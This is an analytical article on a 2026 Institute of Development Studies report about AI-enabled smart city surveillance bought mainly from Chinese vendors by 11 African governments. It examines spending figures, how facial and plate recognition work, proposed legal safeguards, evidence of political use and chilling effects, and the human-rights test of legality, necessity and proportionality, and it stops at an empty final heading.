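# Safeguards proposed in the 2026 Institute of Development Studies report on AI surveillance in Africa

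## The report, the surveillance systems and the list of safeguards

Smart city surveillance uses networks of cameras to monitor public places. Software at a central control room analyses the images, often with artificial intelligence (AI). Vendors also call these networks "safe city" systems. They differ from older closed-circuit television (CCTV) mainly in two functions. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify or track a person. Number plate recognition software reads the plates of passing vehicles and records the time and place. At least 11 African governments have bought such systems, mainly from Chinese companies.

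The widest study of these purchases is the Institute of Development Studies' *Smart city surveillance in Africa: Mapping Chinese AI surveillance across 11 countries*, published on 12 March 2026. The report argues that governments often use the cameras to monitor their critics, and it proposes legal and institutional safeguards against this.

### Who produced the report, and from what evidence

The Institute of Development Studies (IDS) is a research and teaching institute in Brighton, England, that works in partnership with the University of Sussex. The report's authors come from the African Digital Rights Network, which IDS convenes. According to the institute's launch text, IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), the network's 50 members are activists, analysts and academics from 20 African countries.

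Wairagala Wakabi and Tony Roberts edited the report. Wakabi heads the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a digital rights organisation in Uganda. The launch text describes Roberts as an independent digital rights researcher, but *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, calls both editors IDS research fellows. That seems inconsistent with Wakabi's post at CIPESA. Biometric Update also names the funder as the Open Society Foundation, a philanthropy that supports many rights groups.

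Some of the people who gathered the evidence also campaign on the subject. This matters more for the recommendations and any judgement about a government's motives than for the spending figures, which other researchers could check against the same public accounts.

The 11 countries are Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Each has its own study, by researchers who drew on their experience of the country. They took spending figures from public accounts where these existed and searched court records for prosecutions that relied on camera footage. Some of the evidence is weaker. In Mozambique, the researchers compared the locations of cameras with the areas where the opposition is strong. Others can verify the locations, but the reason for choosing them is an inference. In Zimbabwe, the researchers recorded government critics' fears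 that the police use facial recognition against them. These fears are good evidence that the critics feel watched, but much weaker evidence that anyone is watching them in particular.

### How a system works, from camera to police action

The Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks* describes a typical purchase as a package of thousands of CCTV cameras with face and number plate recognition, plus a command and control room in a data centre from which police can follow people through public space in real time. Several companies may supply parts of the package. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports an example from the researchers in which Hikvision supplies the cameras and Huawei or ZTE builds and services the control centre, all under a single Chinese loan.

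The cameras send video over a network to software that finds the faces in each frame and converts each one into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. To identify someone, the software compares the new template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. If the score passes a threshold that the operator has set, the system reports a match. Lowering the threshold helps the system miss fewer of the people the police are looking for but produces more false matches, and no setting removes both errors.

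The more faces the software has to search, the more false matches it produces. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If the police keep a watchlist of 1,000 faces, each passer-by has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match, so a junction with 50,000 passers-by a day would produce about 50 false alerts a day. If five people on the list also walked past and the software caught all five, 50 of the 55 alerts would still be wrong. If the police instead searched a national register of ten million faces at the same error rate, each passer-by would produce about ten false matches, and an officer would have to choose among the candidates. Real error rates vary with the software, the lighting and the camera angle, but the arithmetic explains why a system can perform well in a vendor's demonstration and still send police to the wrong person.

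Number plate recognition is simpler. The software locates the plate, reads the characters and stores them with the time and the camera's position. One reading reveals little, but a few weeks of readings from many cameras form a record of where a car goes, and a vehicle register links the car to its owner.

According to ADF Magazine, a publication of the United States military's Africa Command, the software can check footage at once against identity registers, administrative files, driver's licences and telephone records. Huawei and ZTE use the term "city brain" for the centre where these data networks merge. Without links to such records, a camera system can show only that the same face appeared at two places. The links let an operator go from a face to a name, and perhaps to a phone number, without further investigation.

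The police carry out the last step, either live or retrospectively. In live use, an alert appears on a screen in the control room and an operator decides whether to send officers. In retrospective use, someone searches stored footage or plate logs after an event, for instance to find out who attended a march. Retrospective searches need no watchlist in advance, but they are possible only while the system still holds the data. Wakabi has said that authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe continue to identify and monitor protesters after protests end.

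Each safeguard applies at some stage of this process. A retention limit would restrict how long footage is stored, a judge would have to approve the decision to search for or follow a person, and people who were wrongly matched could seek redress.

### What the governments spent

*Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026), an article on a Nigerian business news site, gives the most detailed published breakdown of the report's costs and camera counts by country. The camera counts are as of 2025. The last column below divides each country's cost by its number of cameras.

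| Country | Reported cost (US$ million) | Smart cameras | Cost per camera (US$, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | 110,000 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | 131,000 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 | 334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | 327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | no figure | – |
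| Algeria | no figure | 5,000 | – |
| Rwanda | no figure | 849 | – |

The camera counts for the ten countries add up to 35,542, the total Ozibo reported, so that total leaves out Zimbabwe. According to ADF Magazine, the typical purchase in the report was 2,000 to 5,000 cameras, but only four of the ten counts fall in that range (Kenya, Mauritius, Uganda and Algeria).

The cost per camera runs from about $10,000 in Egypt to more than $330,000 in Senegal. This gap is too large to come from camera prices alone. Part of it must come from what else the contracts include, such as control centres, cabling, software and years of maintenance, and part probably comes from missing spending records, most likely Egypt's. Recorded spending is therefore a poor guide to how closely a government watches its streets. Egypt has more than 13 times as many cameras as Mozambique, for well under half the recorded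 spending.

The report puts the total at "at least" $2 billion, and the launch text gives four reasons for treating this as a minimum. Surveillance budgets are often secret. The researchers found no figures for two of the 11 countries studied, which from Ozibo's list must be Algeria and Rwanda. The public accounts of the other nine were incomplete. Finally, the study covers only 11 of Africa's 55 countries. This last reason doesn't affect the total for the 11, but it means that spending elsewhere in Africa is left out. Ghana, for example, is installing Huawei facial recognition cameras in Accra and its regional capitals, and Guinea's transitional council signed a $56 million agreement on 13 March 2026, the day after the report came out.

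Roberts told the magazine *Jeune Afrique* that the market across the continent could reach $10 billion. Scaling the $2 billion for 11 countries up to all 55 gives the same figure. If he calculated it this way, the estimate assumes that the other 44 countries spend as much on average as the 11, which is doubtful because the 11 include several of Africa's larger economies.

The published totals differ slightly. Two Nigerian accounts, Ozibo's and Tech Digest's *Nigeria leads Africa in AI surveillance spending with $470 million outlay*, give $2.1 billion, but the nine costs in the list add up to $1.926 billion. The figure Roberts gave *Jeune Afrique*, "nearly $2 billion", fits that sum better. The difference of about $174 million may come from contracts that the researchers counted in the total but not under a country, or from rounding and figures given as "over" an amount, such as Nigeria's.

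The average is a bigger problem because it cannot cover all 11 countries. In a passage that Ozibo quoted, the report states that the countries studied "have each spent an average of US$240 million", and ADF Magazine's *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans' Freedoms* (2026) repeats this as an average for all 11. That would put total spending at $2.64 billion, about half a billion more than the highest reported total. The average roughly fits the nine countries with known costs, since nine times $240 million is $2.16 billion, which is close to $2.1 billion. The itemised costs fit less well, because they add up to $1.926 billion, or $214 million each for nine countries and $175 million each for 11. The closest match comes from leaving out Zimbabwe as well, since the remaining eight countries spent $1.916 billion, or $239.5 million each. These eight are also the only ones with both a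 cost and a camera count, so they may well be the set that the researchers averaged.

ADF Magazine also says Nigeria spent the $470 million in 2025. The launch text describes the same sum as Nigeria's spending "to date", and the report, as quoted by Ozibo, says the systems have been in place for between five and ten years, so the sum is surely cumulative. The new total therefore cannot be compared with an earlier one from the same researchers. The figure in the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) was annual, covered five countries and included digital surveillance technology in general.

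The total is also better taken as a rough minimum for what the governments have agreed to pay than as money already spent. According to AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance, the Mauritian police signed a 20-year lease with the operator Mauritius Telecom in December 2017 for cameras and a control centre, at $410 million before value added tax. Unless Mauritius paid in advance, much of that money is still owed. Zambia's $210 million is exactly the price of a contract that its government signed with ZTE in January 2013, according to AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project*, but a minister cancelled the tender that September. The loan in the record's title is smaller. A later contract may have had the same price, or the researchers may have used the price of the old one.

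Even the lowest sum is close to $2 billion, and Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, as Shinn (2026) also noted in *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries*. According to Ozibo, South Korea and Russia also supplied three countries each, the United Arab Emirates supplied two, and the United States, Israel, France, Spain, Iran and Japan each supplied one. A safeguard that covered only Chinese vendors would therefore miss part of the market.

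### The safeguards

Biometric Update has the longest list of the report's recommendations, and Ozibo adds detail on courts and oversight. Four further proposals come from an interview with Wakabi that CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, published on 7 April 2026 as *AI*. The table lists these four separately so that readers don't mistake comments an editor made a month later for the report's recommendations.

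| Safeguard | What it would require | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A specific law | A statute on surveillance of public places would define who may collect data, for which uses and under what conditions. | Accounts of the report (Biometric Update, Ozibo) |
| Judicial authorisation | A judge would decide beforehand whether the monitoring is legal, necessary and proportionate. | Accounts of the report (Biometric Update, Ozibo) |
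| Retention limits | The law would restrict how long technology providers may keep recorded data. | Account of the report (Biometric Update) |
| Contracts that protect data sovereignty | Governments would negotiate terms that keep the data under national control and limit its transfer abroad. | Account of the report (Biometric Update) |
| Open procurement | Governments would buy surveillance systems in a way that the public can examine. | Account of the report (Biometric Update); Wakabi repeats it in the interview |
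| Independent oversight | A body separate from government, police and judiciary would monitor surveillance and publish transparency reports. | Accounts of the report (Biometric Update, Ozibo) |
| Redress | People whom surveillance errors or abuse have harmed would have an easy route to a remedy. | Accounts of the report (Biometric Update, Ozibo) |
| Prior impact assessment | Independent assessors would study a system's effects on human rights before a government introduces it. | Wakabi's interview (CIVICUS) |
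| Restrictions on facial recognition | Regulations would limit the use of facial recognition and other AI tools. | Wakabi's interview (CIVICUS) |
| Parliamentary scrutiny | Members of parliament, alongside the courts, would examine how the authorities use the systems. | Wakabi's interview (CIVICUS) |
| Export controls | Exporting states and donors would put stricter conditions on selling and financing the technology. | Wakabi's interview (CIVICUS) |

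The two groups are less distinct for impact assessments than for the other safeguards. In the March launch text, Wakabi already wanted governments to ensure that effects on human rights "have been fully assessed and shared with the public". The April interview added that the assessment should be independent and done before the system is introduced. Export controls are the only item on the list that does not depend on the government that runs the cameras.

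The accounts of the report also differ on two points that would matter in drafting a law. According to Biometric Update, a judge's approval is necessary only for "certain kinds of monitoring", while Ozibo's account would require a prior court warrant for surveillance activities in general. Courts cannot issue a warrant for every passer-by filmed by cameras that run all day, so the broader rule would either stop such cameras altogether or, in practice, apply only to certain kinds of monitoring. The second difference is over retention, where Biometric Update's wording covers data that technology providers keep. Taken literally, that would restrict Huawei or Hikvision but let the police store footage for as long as they liked.

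Biometric Update opens its account by warning that countries risk "collapsing into digital authoritarianism" unless they "quickly" put safeguards in place. Both phrases are the outlet's own. The article puts quotation marks around words it took from the report, such as "no compelling evidence", but not around these. The launch text contains no such deadline. Wakabi came closest to one in the April interview, where he said that "without urgent action" the systems would keep expanding and people's rights would keep shrinking. He named no date, and he described a gradual loss of rights rather than a collapse.

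## What digital authoritarianism means and how surveillance could lead to it

Researchers often use the term "digital authoritarianism" without defining it, according to *Digital authoritarianism*, a literature review by Roberts and Oosterom, one of whom co-edited the IDS report. The definition matters because it determines how much critics of surveillance cameras have to prove.

### What the term covers

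Most definitions of digital authoritarianism depend on a government's purpose. *Defining Digital Authoritarianism* (Pearson, 2024) compares several. Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole apply the term only to authoritarian regimes that use digital technology to surveil, repress and manipulate people. Steven Feldstein, who prefers "digital repression", includes any state that uses such technology to deter activities or beliefs that challenge it. Feldstein's definition fits the 11 African countries better because they include Mauritius and Senegal, where voters have removed governments, as well as Algeria and Egypt.

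Pearson objects that outsiders often cannot establish a government's purpose, and that people may feel the same pressure whatever the purpose is. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bahrain and Norway both introduced intrusive contact-tracing apps. Nobody outside Bahrain's government can be sure whether it wanted to protect its citizens or to watch them. Norway's motives look benign, and it switched its app off after Amnesty International criticised it, but someone who worried about the data might still have stayed away from a protest. Pearson would therefore define digital authoritarianism to include any digital technology that promotes authoritarianism, whatever anyone intended. Critics would not have to prove a motive, but the definition is very broad. It even covers loneliness caused by technology, and almost any citywide camera network would qualify once people noticed it.

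For judging safeguards, it is more useful to define digital authoritarianism narrowly, as a government's use of digital technology to monitor, deter or punish opposition and so escape accountability. The accountability condition follows *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere* (Glasius and Michaelsen, 2018), which calls a practice illiberal if it violates a person's autonomy and dignity, and authoritarian if it sabotages accountability. Elected governments can engage in both kinds of practice. *Digital Authoritarianism*, by Gohdes, Koh and Schumann, also defines the term by practices, which aim to manufacture support for the incumbent, weaken existing opposition and prevent future opposition. In a one-page summary, Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025) list mass surveillance as a form of prevention, along with the deterrent effect of people knowing about it. Cameras on street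 poles could be used both to monitor people and to deter them from opposing the government.

Lawful policing can use the same cameras, but it follows a legal procedure first. Glasius and Michaelsen call surveillance arbitrary when it lacks a precise, specific and proportionate legal procedure. For eavesdropping, they would require a warrant that is based on reasonable suspicion, names the person and states the purpose, the means and a time limit. Police who follow a robbery suspect through a camera network under comparable conditions are doing ordinary police work.

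Mass surveillance in a democracy is harder to classify. The United States National Security Agency (NSA) secretly collected communications data in bulk for years under two presidents. Glasius and Michaelsen regard this collection as illiberal because it invaded privacy without individual suspicion, and they treat sustained secrecy and disinformation as a separate, authoritarian practice. On this view, a democracy can violate privacy on a huge scale without using the data against its opposition, but it moves towards authoritarianism when it also keeps voters, courts and parliament from finding out and objecting.

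A third distinction is between digital authoritarianism and older repression. Governments had informers and files long before they had facial recognition. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), an opinion article, points out that states have collected tax, bank and communications records for decades, but that even the Soviet secret police lacked the staff to read everything they gathered. AI makes such archives searchable in seconds, and a large enough reduction in the work required may change what a government attempts. Still, if police jail a critic for a social media post in a city that happens to have smart cameras, the cameras have not contributed to the repression. They contribute when they help police find, follow or frighten someone whom police would otherwise have missed.

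### The argument and its premises

Wakabi's and Roberts's public statements amount to an argument with three premises:

1. Smart city systems can identify a government's critics.
2. Governments have reason to use them for this.
3. Nothing effective stops them.

The conclusion is that governments will track their critics and that other people will give up lawful protest and speech for fear of being tracked too.

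The first premise is more plausible for known critics than for unknown ones. At the illustrative error rate used earlier, one false match per million comparisons, police watching for 200 opposition figures at a junction with 50,000 passers-by a day would get about 10 false alerts daily, which a control room can handle. If they instead tried to identify everyone at a march of 10,000 people from a national register of ten million, they would get about 100,000 false matches. Cameras alone would therefore be a poor way to identify a crowd, though phone records or a shortlist of suspects would reduce the number of false matches.

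The report also finds that few prosecutions have relied on the footage, which raises the question of why cameras would work so well against protesters. One possible explanation is that a conviction needs proof, whereas police can detain, question or threaten someone on a weak match. Another is that the police don't use the systems very effectively for either purpose.

The researchers' main evidence for the second premise is repurposing, in which a government buys a system for one stated aim, such as fighting crime, and uses it for another, such as tracking protesters. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out*, they said that African governments did this frequently where legal oversight was weak. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) attributes the purchases to availability and price, and to hopes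 that the technology would fill infrastructure gaps and meet local security threats. But a police force that buys cameras to catch thieves might later use them to track protesters, so an innocent purchase offers little reassurance about later use.

Clear gaps in formal safeguards support the third premise. Biometric Update reports that almost all of the 11 countries lack legislation dedicated to public cameras, facial recognition or AI. CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a law firm's summary of the report, adds that none of them assessed the risks to human rights before starting its projects. ADF Magazine reports that the researchers found no adequate means of redress in any of the 11. The word "nothing" in the premise is still too strong, because a government without a camera law may lack money or trained operators, and in some of these countries it may have to fear a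 court or an election. But passing a statute would not by itself make the premise false, since Global Voices notes that states have used their older records with little restraint even where protections existed on paper.

### Evidence of political use in five countries

Wakabi's interview and CMS's summary contain reports of varying precision, some of which concern phones or don't specify the technology. Neither describes a well-documented case, which would name a person or an event and show, from a police statement, a court file or a system log, that cameras led the authorities to that person or event. The table separates these reports from fears.

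| Country | Reported about cameras | Reported about other or unspecified surveillance | Feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Authorities use facial recognition to identify and monitor critics. | Huawei staff helped the state to enter an opposition leader's accounts. | Surveillance would threaten critics around the 2026 elections. |
| Zimbabwe | Authorities use facial recognition to identify and monitor critics. | Informers infiltrate activist groups. | Police target critics with facial recognition. |
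| Mozambique | Cameras stand where the opposition is concentrated. | – | – |
| Kenya | – | Authorities monitored activists during the 2024 and 2025 protests. | – |
| Algeria | Security forces made smart city systems a main tool. | Authorities arrested people over a protest hashtag. | Cameras will deter future demonstrations. |

The March launch text reported only critics' fears about Zimbabwe. In the CIVICUS interview in April, Wakabi stated as fact that facial recognition had been used against critics in Zimbabwe and Uganda, but he didn't name a case. He may know of cases, but he offered no new public evidence.

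The most specific allegation in Uganda is that hacking with Huawei's help gave the state access to the WhatsApp and Skype accounts of the opposition leader Robert Kyagulanyi in 2018. Kisakye, in *Uganda President in the CCTV control room*, attributes the claim to the civil society group Unwanted Witness, which says that mass arrests followed, before and after the 2021 elections. If true, this is good evidence for the second premise, because the government used a foreign supplier's help against its main rival. It is little evidence for the first, since intercepting messages doesn't require a camera. Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda’s expanding digital surveillance* reports the fears about the 2026 elections, which are about the country's surveillance in general.

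In April, Wakabi said that authorities in Mozambique had "reportedly" installed cameras in opposition areas. Even if they did, the reason may not have been political, since cameras usually go to dense city districts and the opposition may also do well there. A comparison of districts with similar density and recorded crime but different voting patterns would help test this. If opposition districts still had more cameras, the suspicion of political targeting would be much harder to dismiss.

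In its sentence on Kenya, CMS reports that surveillance was used to monitor activists during the 2024 and 2025 protests and that several were later abducted. It does not specify there whether the authorities used cameras, phone data, social media or informers, or who carried out the abductions. The order of events is consistent with the researchers' argument, but equally consistent with an explanation that doesn't involve cameras.

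Algeria shows why the distinction matters. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the report's Algerian study, described smart city projects that became primary tools of the security forces. According to CMS, no one can confirm that cameras led to protesters' arrests, but the possibility alone deters people from taking part. Police also had other ways to find protesters, since officers at a march can seize the people in front of them. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2021* (2021), the authorities made hundreds of arrests during the early 2020 protests of the Hirak, the country's mass protest movement, and released most people the same day. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) reports that five years later the authorities arrested several dozen people who had used the hashtag #ManichRadi to express discontent online. A court sentenced one of the activists, Mohamed Tadjadit, to five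 years in prison in connection with his posts.

### The chilling effect and how to measure it

Jouini's point about deterrence holds even if cameras never lead to an arrest. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or assembly because they fear being watched. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, add that some people who don't expect prison still hold back because they don't want the state to notice them. A camera that doesn't work could therefore have this effect if people think it works.

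This makes the effect hard to measure, because a researcher has to know what people would have done without surveillance. Someone who says they stayed at home because of the cameras might have stayed at home anyway. Researchers can look for changes in behaviour after people suddenly become more aware of surveillance. Murray and colleagues cite research which found that, after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's programmes in 2013, people made fewer online searches for information that might look suspicious. Such studies can measure a change in behaviour, but they cannot show whether a political movement fell apart.

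Murray and colleagues instead interviewed 44 people, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, who had all experienced direct government surveillance or strongly suspected it. The interviewees included opposition members, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists. The researchers asked about concrete experiences and what people had changed as a result, then grouped the answers by theme.

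In both countries, people described censoring themselves, avoiding anyone they believed to be under surveillance, and losing trust in fellow activists. A Ugandan who appeared on television said that station owners had asked for a milder tone, and that "now I have to talk in parables". The loss of trust may do more political damage than the self-censorship, because a movement that recruits only people its members already trust will struggle to become a mass movement. A Zimbabwean activist described giving up on large demonstrations and organising small ones among trusted friends, because anyone new might be an informer.

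The study is good evidence that fear of surveillance changes what prominent activists do in these two countries. It cannot show how common the effect is, because the researchers deliberately chose people under pressure and had no comparison group. It also cannot separate the effect of cameras from that of other surveillance, because the interviewees faced physical and digital surveillance together and informers figure heavily in their accounts. Murray and colleagues think the techniques cannot reasonably be separated because states combine them. That approach is reasonable for studying activists' experiences, but it does not show how much would change if a government removed its cameras and kept its informers.

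The study is also not independent of the IDS report, since Wakabi is a co-author. *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) examines the chilling effect in Zimbabwe, but all five researchers also worked on the two-country study, and the title quotes one of that study's interviewees. The two articles are best counted as one body of evidence.

Researchers could isolate the cameras' effect by comparing protest attendance before and after installation in districts that received them and similar districts that did not. If attendance fell more in the districts with cameras, and arrests and police numbers had changed equally in both groups, the cameras would be the likely cause. Researchers could also survey people to compare willingness to protest between those who know about the cameras and those who don't, although those who know may already be more politically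 active.

### Whether governments buy surveillance after unrest

Better statistics exist on the purchases themselves, mostly from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest and whether it then reduces unrest. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*, they catalogued 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and examined nearly three million government contracts. Their basic model for each prefecture (a unit of local government) and quarter is:

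AI(i, t+1) = β × Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) × X(i) + ε(i, t)

The left side of the equation is the amount of facial recognition that police in prefecture i bought in the following quarter. The term α(t) accounts for anything that affected all of China in a given quarter, and γ(i) for lasting differences between prefectures. X(i) stands for local characteristics such as income and population, whose influence may vary over time, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The main estimate, β, was about 0.20, which means that a rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) preceded a rise in purchases of about 0.20 standard deviations.

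Unrest and purchases might still share a hidden cause, so the economists used only the part of unrest they could predict from local weather combined with whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day. Weather affects whether people protest but has no obvious direct effect on police software orders. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38, which supports the view that unrest causes the purchases.

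They then found that protest-friendly weather raised unrest less in prefectures where the police had more AI. They found no such relationship for AI bought by other government agencies, so the result probably doesn't just reflect a richer or more modern local government. This is the strongest evidence that facial recognition suppresses protest in practice. But it comes from a state with far more cameras, police and linked data than most African governments have, and Beraja and colleagues caution against attributing China's political stability mainly to AI.

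In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 1,636 surveillance AI deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries from 2008 to 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. There was no such pattern among mature democracies or in trade in other advanced technologies such as robotics. Purchases were not already rising before the unrest, which makes a coincidence less likely.

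These results support the second premise, with some qualifications. Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI, averaging 18.2 deals each against 8.5 for the other group, so buying it is not a sign of authoritarian intent. The two groups differ in when they buy it, from whom, and how much they buy relative to other advanced technology. The data consist of deals, many of which the team found through company announcements, and a deal for 100 cameras counts as much as one for 5,000. The main analysis also covers only the 100 largest economies, which probably excludes several of the 11 African countries, such as Rwanda and Mauritius.

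### Whether regimes or cameras cause repression

In the trade study by Beraja and colleagues, imports of Chinese surveillance technology during unrest coincided with a wider decline in political institutions in autocracies and weak democracies. A sceptic could argue that the cameras played no role in this decline, because a frightened government that arrests opponents, pressures judges and buys surveillance equipment all at once would have done the first two anyway. The study also found no erosion of electoral institutions when mature democracies imported the technology, which supports the sceptic's argument. The Algerian hashtag arrests and the Zimbabwean informers support it too.

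The sceptic is probably right that cameras rarely turn a tolerant government into a repressive one, but they may still do harm in the hands of a government that already wants to repress. The Chinese results compare prefectures under one regime, and those with more police AI still saw less unrest when the weather favoured unrest. Chinese police also hired fewer staff after buying facial recognition and moved towards higher-skilled desk jobs. If repression takes fewer people, a government can do more of it with the same staff and needs the loyalty of fewer officers. Nobody has measured how much easier the technology makes repression in Kampala or Harare.

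This affects which safeguards can work in a given country. Requiring a judge's approval offers little protection where the government controls the judges, and Bulelani Jili of Georgetown University warned that a new law may even give the monitoring legal cover. Measures that limit what the system can do are more promising there, such as fewer cameras, less stored footage, no link to identity registers, or an exporter's refusal to sell. But a repressive government has little reason to accept the measures that need its cooperation. Safeguards have a better chance where courts and elections still restrain the government, and those countries have reason to adopt them even if they trust their present leaders. As Pearson notes, surveillance infrastructure leaves people vulnerable to future leaders with authoritarian aims, whatever its builders intended.

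## Whether the surveillance is legal, necessary and proportionate

Courts that can still restrain a government need a standard for judging its surveillance. Wakabi used one in the launch text that IPS published, arguing that large-scale AI surveillance of public places is not "legal, necessary or proportionate" to the legitimate aim of providing security. Human rights lawyers apply this test to most limits on rights, and a system must meet all three requirements to pass.

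### What each part requires

The most detailed African version of the test is Principle 9 of the *Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (2019). The declaration comes from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union body that monitors the continent's main human rights treaty, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Principle 9 covers limits on expression and on access to information, but lawyers judge interference with privacy in much the same way.

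Legality means that the interference is based on a law that is clear, precise, accessible and foreseeable. People should be able to work out beforehand when the police may identify them. A secret directive fails this requirement, and so does a statute that only tells the police to keep order. Under the Declaration, an independent body should also oversee any such law, and an impartial court should hear appeals.

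A surveillance measure is necessary if it meets a "pressing and substantial need" and is the least restrictive way of achieving its aim. A camera system fails this test if it does not improve security, or if a less restrictive measure, such as street lighting or ordinary CCTV, would improve it as much.

A measure is proportionate if its benefit outweighs the harm it does to people's rights. Even a measure that is the only way to reach an aim may do too much harm.

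A surveillance system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. If the police use facial recognition for a day to find a kidnapped child in a country with no law on it, the search is probably necessary and proportionate, but it is not legal. Facial recognition authorised by a precise statute is legal but unnecessary in a car park where ordinary cameras already prevent most thefts. A precise statute could also let the police follow every pedestrian in a city to catch every pickpocket. That might be necessary, since nothing milder would catch them all, but few judges would call it proportionate.

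Principle 9 also requires a legitimate aim, such as national security or public order. Wakabi calls security a legitimate aim, but the launch text describes crime and terrorism as a "pretence" for the purchases. If a government actually bought its cameras to track opponents, they fail this condition, whatever their effect on crime. Because such motives are hard to prove, most challenges will probably depend on the other three requirements.

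Wakabi's claim has the best support on legality, because almost none of the 11 countries has a dedicated law. A government could answer that its police or data protection act is enough, but that depends on how precise the act is. The Institute of Development Studies' *Surveillance Law in Africa*, an earlier review of six countries, found that existing surveillance laws lacked precision and privacy safeguards. It also found that state agencies regularly went beyond what those laws allowed, and it recorded no prosecution of a state employee for doing so. A country that has a statute can therefore still fail on legality if the police ignore it.

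Mutuma (2025), in *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa*, takes the more permissive view that official monitoring is illegal only if the state has a motive to repress people or restrict their liberties. This is hard to reconcile with Principle 9 of the Declaration, under which even well-meaning police need a law that tells people what to expect.

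### Where the test comes from

All 11 countries have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. "Unlawful" covers legality, and the UN committee that monitors the treaty has interpreted "arbitrary" to cover necessity and proportionality. The Covenant explicitly requires restrictions on expression and peaceful assembly to be necessary.

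The African Charter has no express right to privacy. The Commission's *Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) goes through the Charter's rights one by one, so it has chapters on dignity, liberty, expression and assembly but none on privacy. It instead discusses monitoring people without their consent under the right to liberty in Article 6.

The Charter does not include a right to privacy, but the Commission recognised one in Principle 40 of its 2019 Declaration, which covers the protection of personal information. Lawyers can also defend privacy through rights that the Charter does contain. The Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria's *Privacy and personal data protection in Africa advocacy toolkit* describes privacy as vital to other rights, such as dignity and freedom of expression. For example, if cameras deter people from protesting, they limit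 freedom of expression and assembly.

The Declaration carries authority but does not bind states as a treaty would. According to IHRDA, a human rights organisation that publishes African case law, the Commission adopted it under Article 45(1) of the Charter, which lets the Commission formulate principles on which states "may base their legislation". Ilori (2024), in *Protecting digital rights through soft law*, accordingly treats it as soft law, meaning non-binding guidance. A lawyer challenging a camera system would therefore do best to base the claim on the Covenant, or on a national constitution that protects privacy, as Kenya's does, and use the Declaration to add detail.

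### Whether rules for intercepted messages cover street cameras

Principle 41 contains the Declaration's strictest rules on surveillance. It prohibits states from collecting, storing, analysing or sharing people's communications indiscriminately. It allows targeted surveillance if a law authorises it and the state has a specific and reasonable suspicion. The law must require a judge's prior approval, limit the time, place and scope of the surveillance, and provide for notifying the target afterwards.

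All of this concerns communications, not people's faces in the street. The Commission returned to the subject in 2023 with Resolution 573, but *Centre for Human Rights welcomes African Commission’s Resolution* (Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria) shows that the resolution's title again refers to "communication surveillance". MISA's *ACHPR raises concern over mass surveillance* (2024) reports that the Commission reminded states of Principle 41 at the time. A government could fairly answer that neither the resolution nor Principle 41 mentions cameras.

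There is a reasonable case for treating cameras that only film differently from phone interception, because people on a street expect to be seen, while callers expect nobody else to listen. But people don't expect to be recognised at every corner and have each sighting recorded. A month of such records can reveal whom a person meets and where they worship, which is the kind of information that makes phone records sensitive. The comparison with interception is therefore strong for systems that identify people and log their movements.

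Other parts of the Declaration apply directly to cameras. Principle 20 requires states to protect journalists from "unlawful surveillance" of any kind, and Principle 6 extends journalists' protections to human rights defenders. Principle 42 covers all personal information, which would include a face template or a number plate reading linked to an owner. It requires the state to use the data for the purpose it was collected for, so using crime cameras to track protesters would breach it.

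Principle 42 also lists a person's consent among its conditions for using personal data, and Wakabi objects that the systems record people's faces without it. Taken literally, this condition would prevent the police from filming a robber without his consent, so it can't work for cameras in public places. A precise law has to replace individual consent there, which makes the lack of such laws more serious.

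Even if Principle 41 were extended to cameras, a government could still use it to justify a good deal of protest monitoring. The principle permits targeted surveillance on suspicion of a serious crime "or for any other legitimate aim", and public order counts as a legitimate aim.

### Whether the cameras reduce crime or terrorism

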